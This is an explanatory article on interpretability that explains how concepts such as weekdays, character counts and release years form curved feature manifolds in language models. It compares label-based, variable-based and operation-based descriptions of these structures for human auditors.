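# Describing and labeling manifold features for human auditors

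## What a curved feature is, and why a short label does not fit it

A feature manifold is a curve or surface inside a neural network along which the values of one concept, such as dates or temperatures, lie in order. The term is used in interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a trained network's internal numbers stand for. For years, most of the field made the simpler assumption that each concept has its own straight direction. Researchers still work this way, finding a direction and then attaching a phrase to it, but a curve is harder to describe in a phrase.

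A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, the *activation*. The list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number, so we can measure the distance between two activations or describe the shape that many of them form. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents in these activations, for instance that the text is in Arabic or that it mentions the Eiffel Tower. Researchers usually assume that each feature has a *direction*, a straight line in activation space, and that each activation is a sum of contributions from a few features. Under this assumption, the further an activation reaches along a feature's direction, the more strongly that feature is present.

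The standard tool for finding the directions is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions from many activations. Given a new activation, the SAE assigns each direction a strength of zero or more and approximates the activation by adding up the directions, each multiplied by its strength. Training penalizes the SAE for using many directions at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero on any one input. Each dictionary entry, with its direction and its strength on each input, is an SAE feature, which "fires" when its strength is above zero. A feature's meaning is unknown at first, so the current practice is to show a language model some passages on which the feature fires and ask for a short description, the *label*. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that labels are typically 10 to 20 tokens long,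 and describes a check in which a model predicts from the label alone where the feature fires. A typical label, such as "Mentions issues related to food safety", suits a property that a text either has or lacks.

### The weekday circle

The days of the week are the standard example of a feature that a short label does not fit. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) took SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and grouped dictionary entries with similar directions. For each group, they plotted only the part of each activation that the group accounts for. In both models, the plot for one group showed seven clusters of points, one for each day, around a circle in calendar order. The months formed a circle too.

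The weekday circle also appears in later models. In May 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a post that showed the same seven clumps in Llama 3.1 8B, an open Meta model used in much of the recent work. According to the post, "Monday" appears with "Sunday" and "Tuesday" more often than with the other days in human writing, so a model trained on that writing learns similar activations for neighboring days.

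It is easy to run together two counts of dimension here. One number, the angle, is enough to say where on the circle a point lies, so the circle has an *intrinsic dimension* of one. But a circle does not fit on a line. The smallest flat region that holds it is a plane, and this flat region is the *subspace*, with dimension two. (A further axis carries how strongly the feature is present, and Engels and colleagues think of the full structure as a cone.)

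Two dimensions are too few to describe the loop of weekday activations. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, rescaled Mistral's weekday activations to equal length and plotted them in three dimensions. The loop rises and falls in the third dimension, which a view from above hides. They suggest that a network might bend the loop this way to allow more varied readouts. Later layers read an activation largely by taking weighted sums of its entries, and on a flat circle any weighted sum has a single peak and a single trough. It therefore cannot be high on Tuesday and Friday and low in between, but extra bends make this possible. In their worked example, the concept is a line segment, and it takes up *p* + 2 dimensions if weighted sums are to produce every polynomial up to order *p*.

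A curved surface also occupies more dimensions than the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. For example, two numbers give a position in the night sky, but the sphere occupies three dimensions. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) gave seven open models prompts about what lies close to a given star or constellation. In six of the seven, they could read the objects' positions on a sphere from the activations. The fit is rough. For objects left out of the fitting, the median error was at best 12° to 21°, while a constellation typically has a radius of 10° to 15°.

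Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, state the general model behind such examples. An activation is a sum of points, each on a manifold of its own:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i), \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i$$

Here *x* is the activation and *S* is the small set of features present in the input. For each feature *i* in *S*, *m*ᵢ is the point on the manifold ℳᵢ that gives the feature's current value, and *f*ᵢ places that point in activation space. If a manifold is a ray, a half-line from the origin, its term is a fixed direction times a strength. The picture of one direction per feature is the special case in which every manifold is a ray.

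In practice, we can observe the weekday term only as part of the sum. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, collected web excerpts that end in the name of a day and plotted Llama's activation at that last word. Points for the same day were widely scattered, with a typical spread of 0.65 times the circle's radius, compared with a distance of 0.90 between neighboring days. They then made seven versions of each excerpt, identical except for the final day, and subtracted the average activation of the seven from each, which reduced the spread to 0.23. Most of the scatter had come from the preceding text, which shifts all seven days together, roughly as other terms in the sum would.

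Bhalla and colleagues use the formula as a setting in which they can define terms and prove results, and do not claim that real networks obey it. They concede that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope". In mathematics, a manifold must look like flat space close to each of its points. Researchers have only a finite cloud of points that appears to lie on something thin and curved, and whether the strict definition holds is an open problem. The difficulty is clear with the weekdays, where the data are seven clumps and the researcher draws the curve between them.

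### What one phrase leaves out

An auditor is a person who inspects a model for unwanted properties, using a description someone else wrote. They have not seen the plots, so they need to predict from the words alone when the feature is active, where on the manifold a given input lies, and how the model's output changes if someone moves the activation to another point on the manifold.

An auditor given the label "day of the week" can predict that the feature is active on "Thursday" and inactive on "teapot", but little else. The label doesn't convey that the days come in order and form a cycle, and the auditor can't use it to tell which day a particular activation stands for. The label "Wednesday" is too narrow. It covers only one of the seven days, so a reasonable auditor would take the feature for a detector of a single word.

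The omission matters most when someone intervenes. When Goodfire moved Llama's activation from Monday to Friday along the circle, the output probability shifted from Monday to Tuesday and onward through the week. When Goodfire moved it in a straight line across the middle of the circle, the model began to predict words that are not days. An auditor could not have foreseen this difference from the label "day of the week" or from a pair of labels for Monday and Friday.

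Real labels have these faults. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives the example of a temperature curve in Llama. One SAE feature, labeled "Cold weather and its effects", fires at one end of the curve, and another, labeled "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments", fires at the other. Each label is accurate where it applies, but someone who saw them separately in a long list would have no reason to think they belong to one scale. People usually would see them separately, because SAEs tend to cover a manifold with many features that are each active on only part of it, which researchers call tiling.

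Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* lists the labels of 23 SAE features that together reconstruct a single curve. The words along the curve run from perfect rhymes with "-ore", such as "door", through near-rhymes like "car" to poor ones like "wire". Many of the labels concern spelling ("Words beginning with 'Hor'"), one concerns human evolutionary history, and another concerns the boundaries between HTML tags, but none mentions rhyme. Goodfire inferred the rhyme interpretation from the positions of the words, and the post reports no test of whether the model uses this curve when it rhymes. Still, it is hard to see how anyone could infer that interpretation, or any other single account of the curve, from the 23 labels.

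### Three kinds of description

A fuller description can name the variable that runs along the manifold. For the weekdays it would read: *the angle around the circle gives the day of the week, in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday.* An auditor can then place all seven days at once, but may also read meaning into the positions between them, which later evidence weighs against. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved the point toward Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it toward Tuesday, as if the angle tracked time continuously. Gupta and colleagues repeated the test with explicit hours and found real shifts, but none larger than 6.3°, while neighboring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases with no time in them, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size.

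Moving the activation halfway to the next day in prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Pushing it equally far off the circle, along the remaining part of the difference between "late" and "early", changed the prediction by one to two hours. So Llama represents the time of day, but in a different place from the one the named variable would suggest.

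A second option is to divide the manifold into regions and label each one: *the circle has seven regions, one around each day, and the stretches between them have no known meaning.* For weekdays this looks closer to the truth. When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation around the circle at an even pace in an early layer, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly on the way to the next. In a late layer, the same movement changed the output smoothly, and they attribute the smooth steering results from Goodfire's researchers to the use of a late layer. When a prompt expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation stayed in line with one of them and moved toward the center of the circle, rather than into the stretch between the two days.

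Part of the step pattern comes from the output scores of the day names, and weekdays are discrete, so temperatures or colors may well behave differently. A list of regions also loses the order of the days unless someone adds it.

The remaining option is to describe what the model does with the structure: *asked for the day three days after Friday, Llama 3.1 8B adds in ordinary base-ten numbers and turns the sum back into a day.* Most people who have seen the circle would instead guess that the model rotates it by three steps. Early experiments seemed to support that guess. When Engels and colleagues replaced the position on the circle at the word "Monday" with that of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average, the answers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B shifted to match. Berdnikov and Liokumovich still say that models solve the task by rotation.

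In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) could not reliably find the weekday circle at layer 18 on the last token of the question, where Llama 3.1 8B combines the day with the number of days to add. The circle emerges at that token only around layers 22 to 25, after the sum is done. In the months version of the task, they copied the internal result of "six months after August" into an unrelated addition problem. The model tended to answer 14, which is six plus eight, and never named a month.

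The two sets of experiments are compatible, at least as far as the intervention goes, because changing the input day will change the answer however the model does the sum. But the operation can't be inferred from the shape. GPT-2 also has the weekday circle, yet it answered 8 of the 49 weekday questions from Engels and colleagues correctly, about what guessing among seven days would give.

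## One structure described three ways: character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Our description of the weekday circle is pieced together from several teams' work on several models, and some of the pieces conflict. Character counts are a cleaner case because one team described the same structure in all three ways and ran tests that bear on each. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text wrapped at a fixed width. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a small model that their employer, Anthropic, released in 2024.

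### The line-breaking task

Much of the text that models train on, such as source code, email archives and court rulings, is wrapped at a fixed line width. A person can see when a line is nearly full, but a language model receives tokens as numbers, and the number for "aluminum" doesn't show that the word has eight letters. To place a line break correctly, the model has to infer the line width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current line, subtract that count from the width, and check whether the word that should come next fits in the remaining space.

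The paper's running example is a passage wrapped at 50 characters. Its unfinished last line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word should be "aluminum", but adding a space and that word would bring the line to 51, so the correct prediction is a line break. If the atomic number is 50, the next word is "tin", which fits because the line would be 46 characters long.

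To measure this on a larger scale, the team took ordinary prose, removed its line breaks and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. Haiku adapted to every width, and by the third line of a passage it predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

### Ten ranges

The team began with a dictionary of 10 million features from a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that learns from several layers at once. On the word "called" in the aluminum passage, two of the active features seemed to respond to the position in the line, one at counts of roughly 35 to 55 characters and the other at 45 to 65. To find more such features, the team plotted each feature's average strength against the character count, producing a *tuning curve*. Ten features had smooth curves that varied strongly with the count.

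Each of the ten features rises and falls over its own range of character counts. Neighboring ranges overlap, so most counts activate two features, and the ranges widen as the count grows. Gurnee and colleagues compare the features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular spot, and note that biological representations of number widen in a similar way.

An ordered list of the ten ranges is a description by regions. With it, an auditor can predict which features will fire at the 50th character of a line, whatever the words are, and can estimate the position from the two active features. An auditor with only one entry would be no better off than with one of the two temperature labels.

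The team found very similar ranges in dictionaries of three sizes, so they call the division "in some sense canonical". This is evidence against the concern that the ranges come from the dictionary rather than the model, in which case a larger dictionary might divide the same counts into twenty or two hundred ranges. The team suspects that the division is anchored by the start of the line, where the count can go no lower.

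Some features depend on more than the character count. Three fire over about the same stretch, from 20 to 45 characters into the line, but one does so on lines of every width, another mostly on wide lines, and the third mostly when the line is close to full. The label "20 to 45 characters into the line" fits all three, but it would mislead an auditor about when the last two fire.

### One curve

The features' overlapping ranges suggested that they covered something continuous. To see it directly, the researchers averaged the layer 2 activations of all tokens at each character count from 1 to 150. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Six directions accounted for 95% of the variance among the 150 averages.

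In those six dimensions the averages trace a single twisting curve, in order of count. It looks like a helix in the first three dimensions and like a more complicated twist in the other three. The curve has an intrinsic dimension of one, and the subspace that holds it has dimension six. The description by a named variable is now short: *position along the curve gives the number of characters since the last line break.*

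The team also rebuilt the activations using only the ten features and averaged them in the same way. The rebuilt curve stays close to the original, with slight kinks near the features' directions. So ten features, with two or three active at a time, are enough to recover the 150 averages fairly well.

A simpler analysis would have missed the curve. A *linear probe* predicts a quantity by taking a weighted sum of an activation's entries. After layer 1, a probe for the character count reached an R² of 0.985, which means that its predictions accounted for 98.5% of the variance in the true count. It would be natural to conclude that the count has a direction of its own and lies along a straight line. But a weighted sum reads the activations along one direction only, and it can be accurate however much they curve in the others. Take a simple helix, where *c* is the count and ω and β are constants:

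$$h(c) = (\cos \omega c,\ \sin \omega c,\ \beta c)$$

The third coordinate alone recovers *c*, so a probe would score an R² of 1 even though the points lie on a spiral. Similarly, you can identify a step on a spiral staircase by its height, even though the steps don't form a vertical line.

The PCA result rules out the straight line for Haiku, because one direction would then have held all the variance among the averages. The similarities between the averages also rule it out. Averages for neighboring counts point in similar directions, those further apart have negative similarity, and those further apart still have positive similarity again. This pattern is called *ringing*. A straight line can't produce it, because similarity to a fixed point on the line would only keep falling with distance.

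A good probe score doesn't guarantee an orderly curve. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar structures in three open models. For the order of magnitude of numbers in a text, their probes reached an R² of 0.54 to 0.69 on unseen examples, but the averages spread over four or five dimensions with no clear progression from small to large.

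The paper gives two reasons why the network represents a simple count as a curve through six dimensions. First, a curve can keep neighboring counts far enough apart to survive noise while giving all the activations similar lengths. If 150 counts lay on a straight ray, the activation for the last would have to be far longer than the activation for the first. Second, a curve can be rotated, which matters for what later layers do with it.

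### Rotation, subtraction and a flat boundary

An *attention head* is a component that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. It multiplies the current activation by one learned matrix and each earlier activation by another. The larger the dot product of the two results, the more information the head takes from that earlier token.

Each line-break token carries a record of the width of the line it ends, and the widths form a curve of their own. Comparing the count with the width therefore means comparing points on two curves. If **c**ᵢ is the direction for a count of *i* and **w**ₖ the direction for a width of *k*, the head's score is

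$$s(i,k) = (W_Q\,\mathbf{c}_i)\cdot(W_K\,\mathbf{w}_k)$$

where *W*_Q and *W*_K are the two matrices. Before the matrices act, the two directions match best when *i* equals *k*, but the match is weak, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 (1 would mean the same direction). In certain heads, which the authors call *boundary heads*, the matrices rotate one curve against the other. Count *i* then lines up almost perfectly with a width slightly larger than *i*. For a random head in the same layer, there was almost no pattern.

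As a result, a boundary head attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. The same rotation works for every width because it slides the whole count curve along itself. If the counts lay on a straight line, a head could only stretch or shift them. The dot product would then amount to multiplying the count by the width, so the score would keep growing instead of peaking when the line is nearly full.

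The model needs more than one boundary head to represent how many characters remain. The first head examined, for example, gives similar outputs when 5 characters remain and when 17 remain. The heads come in sets of about three, each with a different offset, so their outputs change most over different ranges. One head's output changes most from 0 to 10 and from 15 to 20 characters remaining, another's from 10 to 20, and the last one's from 5 to 15. Each head's output varies almost along a straight line, but their sum is a curve in a plane, with the numbers of remaining characters spaced evenly along it.

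The last step compares this estimate with the length of the next word. About 90% of the way through the network, the directions for the two quantities are nearly at right angles. With *r* characters remaining and a next word of length *l*, the word fits if *r* − *l* is zero or more. Because the two quantities vary along separate directions, the combinations that fit are *linearly separable* from those that don't, meaning a flat boundary can divide them. The researchers computed such a boundary from averages and applied it to real text. It identified where a line break came next with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the error comes from Haiku's guess about the next word rather than the geometry. The researchers think the full decision is more complicated, since many words consist of several tokens.

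Several attention heads build the count together, and none produces the curve alone. Each important head in the first layer contributes a nearly straight ray, and the rays add up to a curve. One of these heads attends to the previous line break for about the first four tokens of a line, pushing the estimate toward 5 to 20 characters. Later in the line, it spreads its attention over recent tokens and pushes the estimate toward 40, then adjusts it down if those tokens are short and up if they are long. Five such heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

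These steps make up a description by operations: *build the count from token lengths, rotate it against the line width to estimate the characters remaining, and break the line if the next word is longer than that.*

### What each test supports

The researchers ran an *ablation*, which means deleting part of an activation to see what gets worse. In one early layer, they set the part of the activation in the count subspace to zero. Haiku's predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. For comparison, the researchers also deleted a random subspace of the same size. The result is good evidence that the count subspace matters for line breaking in particular. It is little evidence of how the counts are arranged within the subspace, since deleting unordered count codes would do the same damage. Deleting a subspace can also remove unrelated features that share it. The researchers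 argue that this is less of a problem here because the count is active on nearly every token, which leaves little room for sharing.

Chaudhari, in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, repeated the ablation at different stages of training in a small network that learned to predict line breaks. The ablation had no effect early in training but did increasing damage as the curve took shape. This is stronger evidence that the damage depends on the curve than a single ablation of a finished model can give.

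A replacement experiment tests the named variable more directly. At the end of the aluminum passage, the team subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count *c*:

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a_{\text{original}} - \mu_{42} + \mu_{c}$$

They did this in three adjacent early layers and made a matching change at the preceding word. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether Haiku predicted a line break. So, at least in this passage, a point on the curve acts as the count the description assigns to it. Gurnee and colleagues also changed the prediction by making a similar replacement in the plane that holds the number of characters remaining. This supports the description by operations, because it shows that the intermediate result in that description affects the decision.

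Evidence from another model is more mixed. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied the corresponding helix in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the model to bring its internal counts closer to an ideal helix, without giving it feedback on its predictions. Its average error in placing line breaks fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, while ordinary training on the correct output reduced it to 4.6. The size of the improvement suggests that the helix is relevant to the task. But when they applied the same method to adding months and then copied only the improved coordinates back into the original model, accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%. The training had evidently changed something else that mattered, so a description of the named structure alone is incomplete.

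The test that best supports the description by operations uses "visual illusions". The researchers looked at what the heads that count characters do in other kinds of text. In git diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a file, some of these heads attend to the marker "@@" where they would normally attend to the previous line break. This makes sense because the line of code begins after the marker. The researchers then inserted "@@" into the aluminum passage without changing the length of the line. As they had predicted, the heads attended to it, which disrupted Haiku's prediction of a line break.

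The researchers inserted 180 two-character sequences in the same places to test whether any odd insertion would have the same effect. Most only moderately changed the probability of a line break, which was originally 0.79, and a line break usually remained the top prediction. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols or delimiters, such as ">>" and "||". Insertions that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to change the prediction more. The effect also appeared when the researchers directly asked Haiku which of two pieces of text was shorter.

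Nobody could have predicted this from the ten ranges or the variable's name. If the heads sometimes treat "@@" as the start of a line, the curve does not always give the number of characters since the last line break, and an auditor who relied on the name would be wrong about text with stray code in it.

None of these interventions tests the ten ranges specifically. The evidence for the ranges is that the tuning curves are smooth, dictionaries of different sizes agree, and the features reconstruct the curve. The ranges therefore summarize the activations well, but they are linked to behavior mostly through the subspace they share with the curve.

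### What each description cost, and the complexity tax

The ranges were the easiest to find, because the dictionary supplied the features before anyone knew what to look for. The team had first tried probes and replacement experiments without the dictionary, and had made little progress. They had trained probes for quantities that Haiku does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of position and line width. They had also started with probes for a single direction, and had not expected the width to appear only at line-break tokens.

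The researchers saw dozens of features that were vaguely about line breaks, and reading the passages on which they fired did not make the differences clear. The features' roles became apparent only when the researchers tested them on synthetic text with known character counts. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found features that track position in several open models, and reports that automated labels often miss this role.

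Describing the named variable took more work. Someone had to guess the variable, build text in which it took every value from 1 to 150, and check the resulting curve. But one sentence then covers every count, including the effect of replacing one with another. Describing the operations took the most work, because it required tracing individual heads through several layers, but it also gave the most surprising predictions. For instance, after finding one boundary head, the researchers correctly predicted that there were others, because a single head could not have produced the curved output.

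Gurnee and colleagues regard the features and the geometry as *dual* descriptions of one object. In the feature description, the position in the line is given by which features fire and how strongly, and a boundary head is a set of connections between count features and width features. In the geometric description, the position is a point on a curve and the head is a rotation. Both descriptions can be true, but the geometric one is simpler. If there were ten width features to go with the ten count features, a full feature description of one boundary head would list a hundred connection strengths, while the geometric description would need one rotation and an offset. A reader who stops at the features therefore has a true but needlessly complicated description, and Gurnee and colleagues call this extra burden a *complexity tax*.

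They expect the duality to hold widely, and in a weak sense it probably does. Bhalla and colleagues point out that a dictionary that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry somewhere in its features, but a person may not be able to find it there. In their experiments, SAEs often covered a manifold with a redundant mixture of narrow and broad features, which they call *dilution*. Haiku's ten orderly ranges look like a favorable case compared with the 23 labels on the rhyme curve.

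A geometric description that would remove the tax is not always available either. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that *parameterizing* a manifold, which means assigning a coordinate such as a count to each of its points, is "expensive in researcher time". It is straightforward for continuous variables that people already know about and hard for concepts with no obvious scale. They describe their result as "an existence proof more than a general recipe". Even a known variable may not produce a simple curve. Bassi and Tomar did not find one for the size of numbers, though they found nearly one-dimensional curves for nesting depth in brackets and column position in tables. Within the line-breaking task, the geometry covers only the counting and comparing. Gurnee and colleagues relied on features alone for the steps that involve meaning, such as predicting "aluminum" as the next word.

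## Describing the structure by a named variable

Character counts were an easy variable to name, since a script can count the characters in any line. For most concepts someone has to guess the variable, and a wrong guess may still fit well. The published methods differ in detail but follow roughly the same order:

1. Propose a variable that has a value for every input, such as the year in which a song came out.
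2. Collect inputs that cover the variable's range, and let everything else in them vary independently of it.
3. Fit a curve or surface that gives a point in activation space for each value.
4. Compare rival shapes for the same variable, using inputs that played no part in the fitting.
5. Report the variable's name, unit, range and shape, and say where its scale stretches.

A description for GPT-2 small might read: *calendar year, 1900 to 1999, along an open curve, with recent years much farther apart than early ones.* An auditor could use it to place any year of the century on the curve. The description should also include the layer, the token and the kind of prompt, because the shape can change with any of these.

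### Fitting a curve to release years

The Manifold Probe is a method for the fitting step. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, starts by assuming that an activation is a sum of two parts:

$$x = \phi(z) + \eta(\xi)$$

In the main example, *x* is the activation at the end of a title and *z* is the work's release year. φ(*z*) is the point on the year curve, ξ is everything else about the work, and η(ξ) is what ξ adds to the activation. The researcher observes only *x* and *z*.

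Modell also assumes that *z* and ξ are independent. To see why this matters, take the average activation of all works from one year:

$$\mathbb{E}[x \mid z] = \phi(z) + \mathbb{E}[\eta(\xi) \mid z]$$

Under independence, the last term is the same for every year, so the averages trace the true curve apart from a constant shift. If the older works in the dataset were mostly books and the newer ones mostly songs, the last term would also change with the year. The fitted curve would then mix release year with medium, even with more data of the same kind.

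An ordinary linear probe would predict the year itself. The Manifold Probe also searches over what to predict. It looks for a function *f* of the year and a weighted sum of the activation's entries that agree as closely as possible:

$$\min_{f,\,w,\,b}\ \sum_i \big(f(z_i) - w \cdot x_i - b\big)^2$$

The function must have mean zero and variance one, since otherwise *f* = 0 would give a perfect match. Penalties on wiggly functions and large weights limit overfitting. The probe then looks for another function, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. For each function *f*ₖ, a second regression finds the direction *u*ₖ in which activations move as *f*ₖ changes. Together these give two maps:

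$$\hat\phi(z) = \sum_k u_k f_k(z), \qquad \Psi(x) = \sum_k u_k\,(w_k \cdot x + b_k)$$

The first map turns a year into a point on the curve. The second estimates an activation's position in the curve's subspace, so it also works for a title whose year the auditor doesn't know.

Modell applied the probe to Llama 2-7B with 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, half of them held out for testing. At every layer, the most predictable function was almost exactly the year, which is why an ordinary probe succeeds here too. Other functions were also predictable, and they bend the curve into other dimensions. After a rotation that makes the functions easier to read, the top five at layer 16 roughly separate the decades, with R² between 0.34 and 0.44 on the held-out works.

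For 17,381 places in the United States, the activations encoded the most predictable function more precisely than either latitude or longitude. Many of the rotated functions picked out single states.

To test whether Llama uses the year curve, Modell asked it for the release dates of 1,400 held-out works and added a large multiple of φ̂(*z*) to the activation at the end of each title. This made Llama more likely to answer within two years of the target *z*. The effect was largest at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's decade, and also varied with the target. Llama still answered with a year about as often as before, except when the target was in the 1950s.

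From layer 20 onward, the intervention had no effect, even though the release year remains about as predictable there as in the middle layers. This is probably because later tokens have already picked up the information by then. An auditor who knows only that the curve exists at layer 25 could not use it to change the answer.

The method needs a lot of labeled data. Modell estimates that for the largest current models it might require tens of thousands of examples, or a preliminary PCA to reduce the dimensions.

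### Scoring rival shapes

The Manifold Probe leaves the shape open, and someone still has to look at the result and call it a line or a loop. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, turn that judgment into a score. The user states each candidate shape as a rule for how far apart two values should be. With dates scaled so that 1 January is 0 and 31 December is 1, a straight line puts these two dates at a distance of 1. The rule for a circle is

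$$d(y_i, y_j) = 2\sin\big(\pi \min(\delta,\, 1-\delta)\big), \qquad \delta = |y_i - y_j|$$

which puts them at a distance of 0, and puts 1 January and early July at opposite ends of a diameter. The method then looks for a linear projection *W* into three dimensions in which the distances between activations match the rule. The score, called *stress*, is the mismatch on held-out examples:

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\big(\lVert W x_i - W x_j\rVert - d(y_i,y_j)\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d(y_i,y_j)^2}$$

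The shape with the lowest stress is preferred. The candidates include straight and logarithmic lines, semicircles, circles, and clusters in which all distinct values are equally far apart.

The researchers gave Llama, Qwen and Gemma models short stories about three people, each with a date, a duration or a frequency, followed by a question about them. For calendar dates, a circle fitted best in nearly every model. For durations and frequencies, the best fit was usually a logarithmic line, on which the step from days to weeks is about as long as the step from months to years. The researchers warn that they spaced their test values logarithmically, so the logarithmic fit could come from the dataset.

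Many of the scores were so close that repeated cross-validation left some ties, and the researchers had to resample the data 500 times to establish a clear winner for each task. With that much resampling, even a slight advantage can be statistically significant, so a useful report would give the runner-up and the margin. Tiblias and colleagues also suggest that a model may have several valid shapes for one variable and use different ones depending on context.

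They also added random noise to the activations at the date token. Noise in the fitted subspace lowered accuracy even when that subspace had only two dimensions, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. Like the ablation of the character-count subspace, this experiment does not test the shape inside the subspace.

### Surfaces with two coordinates

Some structures need two variables, such as position in the night sky. Berdnikov and Liokumovich put 85 bright stars, 88 constellations and 15 other objects into 25 prompts each, such as "the closest constellation to X is". They reduced the activations to their top eight principal components, fitted a linear map from these to positions on a sphere, and predicted each object's position from a fit that excluded that object. In the six models where this worked, R² was 65% to 85% at the best layers.

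The researchers then tested two alternatives to this layout. The first was a flat chart of *right ascension* and *declination*, the sky's versions of longitude and latitude, which a model might use to store positions. On such a chart, two neighboring objects on either side of the 0° line of right ascension would be at opposite edges. When the researchers modeled the distances between activations as a combination of the chart and the original layout, right ascension contributed nothing, which counts against the chart. The second alternative was a three-dimensional map that includes each star's distance from Earth. That distance had no consistent relation to how far out a star's activation lies. The type of object did matter, with constellations farther out than stars.

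The sphere is therefore the best of the three shapes, but its function in the models is unclear. When asked directly for coordinates, the reasoning models placed most of the stars and other non-constellation objects within 1° of their true positions, far more precisely than the sphere allows. These models included gpt-oss-120b, the model in which the sphere was barely detectable.

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied a surface whose coordinates are the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a normal distribution. They gave Llama 3.2 1B a long list of whole numbers drawn from such a distribution. After about 100 numbers, Llama's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. The researchers call the model's internal estimate of the distribution a *belief*. When they varied μ from 300 to 700 with σ fixed at 100, the activations traced a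 curve. Varying σ from 20 to 200 with μ fixed at 500 produced another curve.

To read the mean from the activations, they trained a *linear field probe*, an idea from *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields* by Yocum, Allen and colleagues. An ordinary linear probe has one direction for a whole variable, while a linear field probe has a direction for each value, and these directions together form a shape of their own. Yocum and colleagues prove that this shape determines which functions of the variable a weighted sum can read.

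Sarfati and colleagues used nine values of the mean, 50 apart. The probe identified the mean with an accuracy of 0.87 at the first layer and 0.99 at the last, compared with 0.11 for guessing. Directions for nearby means were similar, and the researchers could estimate the direction for 350 from those for 300 and 400, which would not be possible with a probe for unordered classes such as cats and horses. But a probe trained to tell 300 from 350 got steadily worse on pairs farther along the curve, so no single direction can be used to measure the mean across the whole range.

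The directions that separate the values may be arranged differently from the activations. The Manifold Probe makes the same distinction, with *w*ₖ for reading a function and *u*ₖ for the movement it causes. A description should specify which of the two it reports.

The auditor needs a map of the whole surface, because combining separate descriptions of the mean and the spread does not predict the points accurately. The researchers tested this by adding the shift along each curve to the point for μ = 500 and σ = 100, and the predicted points did not match the measured ones.

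Naming only one of the coordinates would mislead in another way. When the numbers switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the mean of Llama's predictions moved quickly, but their spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover. An auditor with the label "mean of the numbers so far" would not expect the widening. They would also expect the mean to move much more slowly than it did, as a running average would.

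### Why the coordinate is not unique

Suppose that γ(θ) gives the point on a curve for each value θ of a variable. Take any smooth, invertible function *h* and define a new coordinate *u* = *h*(θ). Then

$$\tilde\gamma(u) = \gamma\big(h^{-1}(u)\big)$$

passes through exactly the same points in the same order (or in reverse, if *h* is decreasing). If θ is the year, *u* could be the logarithm of the work's age, and the activations alone can't show which is the "real" variable. On a surface there is even more freedom, since the new coordinates can mix the old ones.

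One way to choose is to require that equal steps in the coordinate cover equal distances along the curve. The coordinate with this property is

$$s(\theta) = \int_{\theta_0}^{\theta} \lVert \gamma'(t) \rVert \, dt$$

and it is unique apart from its starting point, direction and unit. Modell and colleagues give a reason to take it seriously. Suppose that the cosine similarity between nearby points depends only on how far apart their concept values are, in the same way everywhere on the curve. They prove that distance along the curve is then proportional to distance in the concept. However, any smooth curve has a coordinate with equal steps, so finding one is no evidence in itself. The finding is informative when that coordinate turns out to be something people recognize.

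One example is the curve for the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small. The years lie along it in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. But recent years are farther apart, so distance along the curve is not proportional to the number of years. Replacing the year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, raised the correlation between distance along the curve and distance on the new scale to 0.99. The rank correlation stayed the same because both scales put the years in the same order.

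If we take the logarithmic scale as exact, the distance between years *a* and *b* is proportional to ln[(2019 − *a*)/(2019 − *b*)]. Equal steps of ten years then cover very different shares of the curve:

| Ten-year step | Length on the log scale | Share of the whole curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 to 1910 | 0.088 | 5% |
| 1950 to 1960 | 0.157 | 9% |
| 1980 to 1990 | 0.296 | 17% |
| 1989 to 1999 | 0.405 | 23% |

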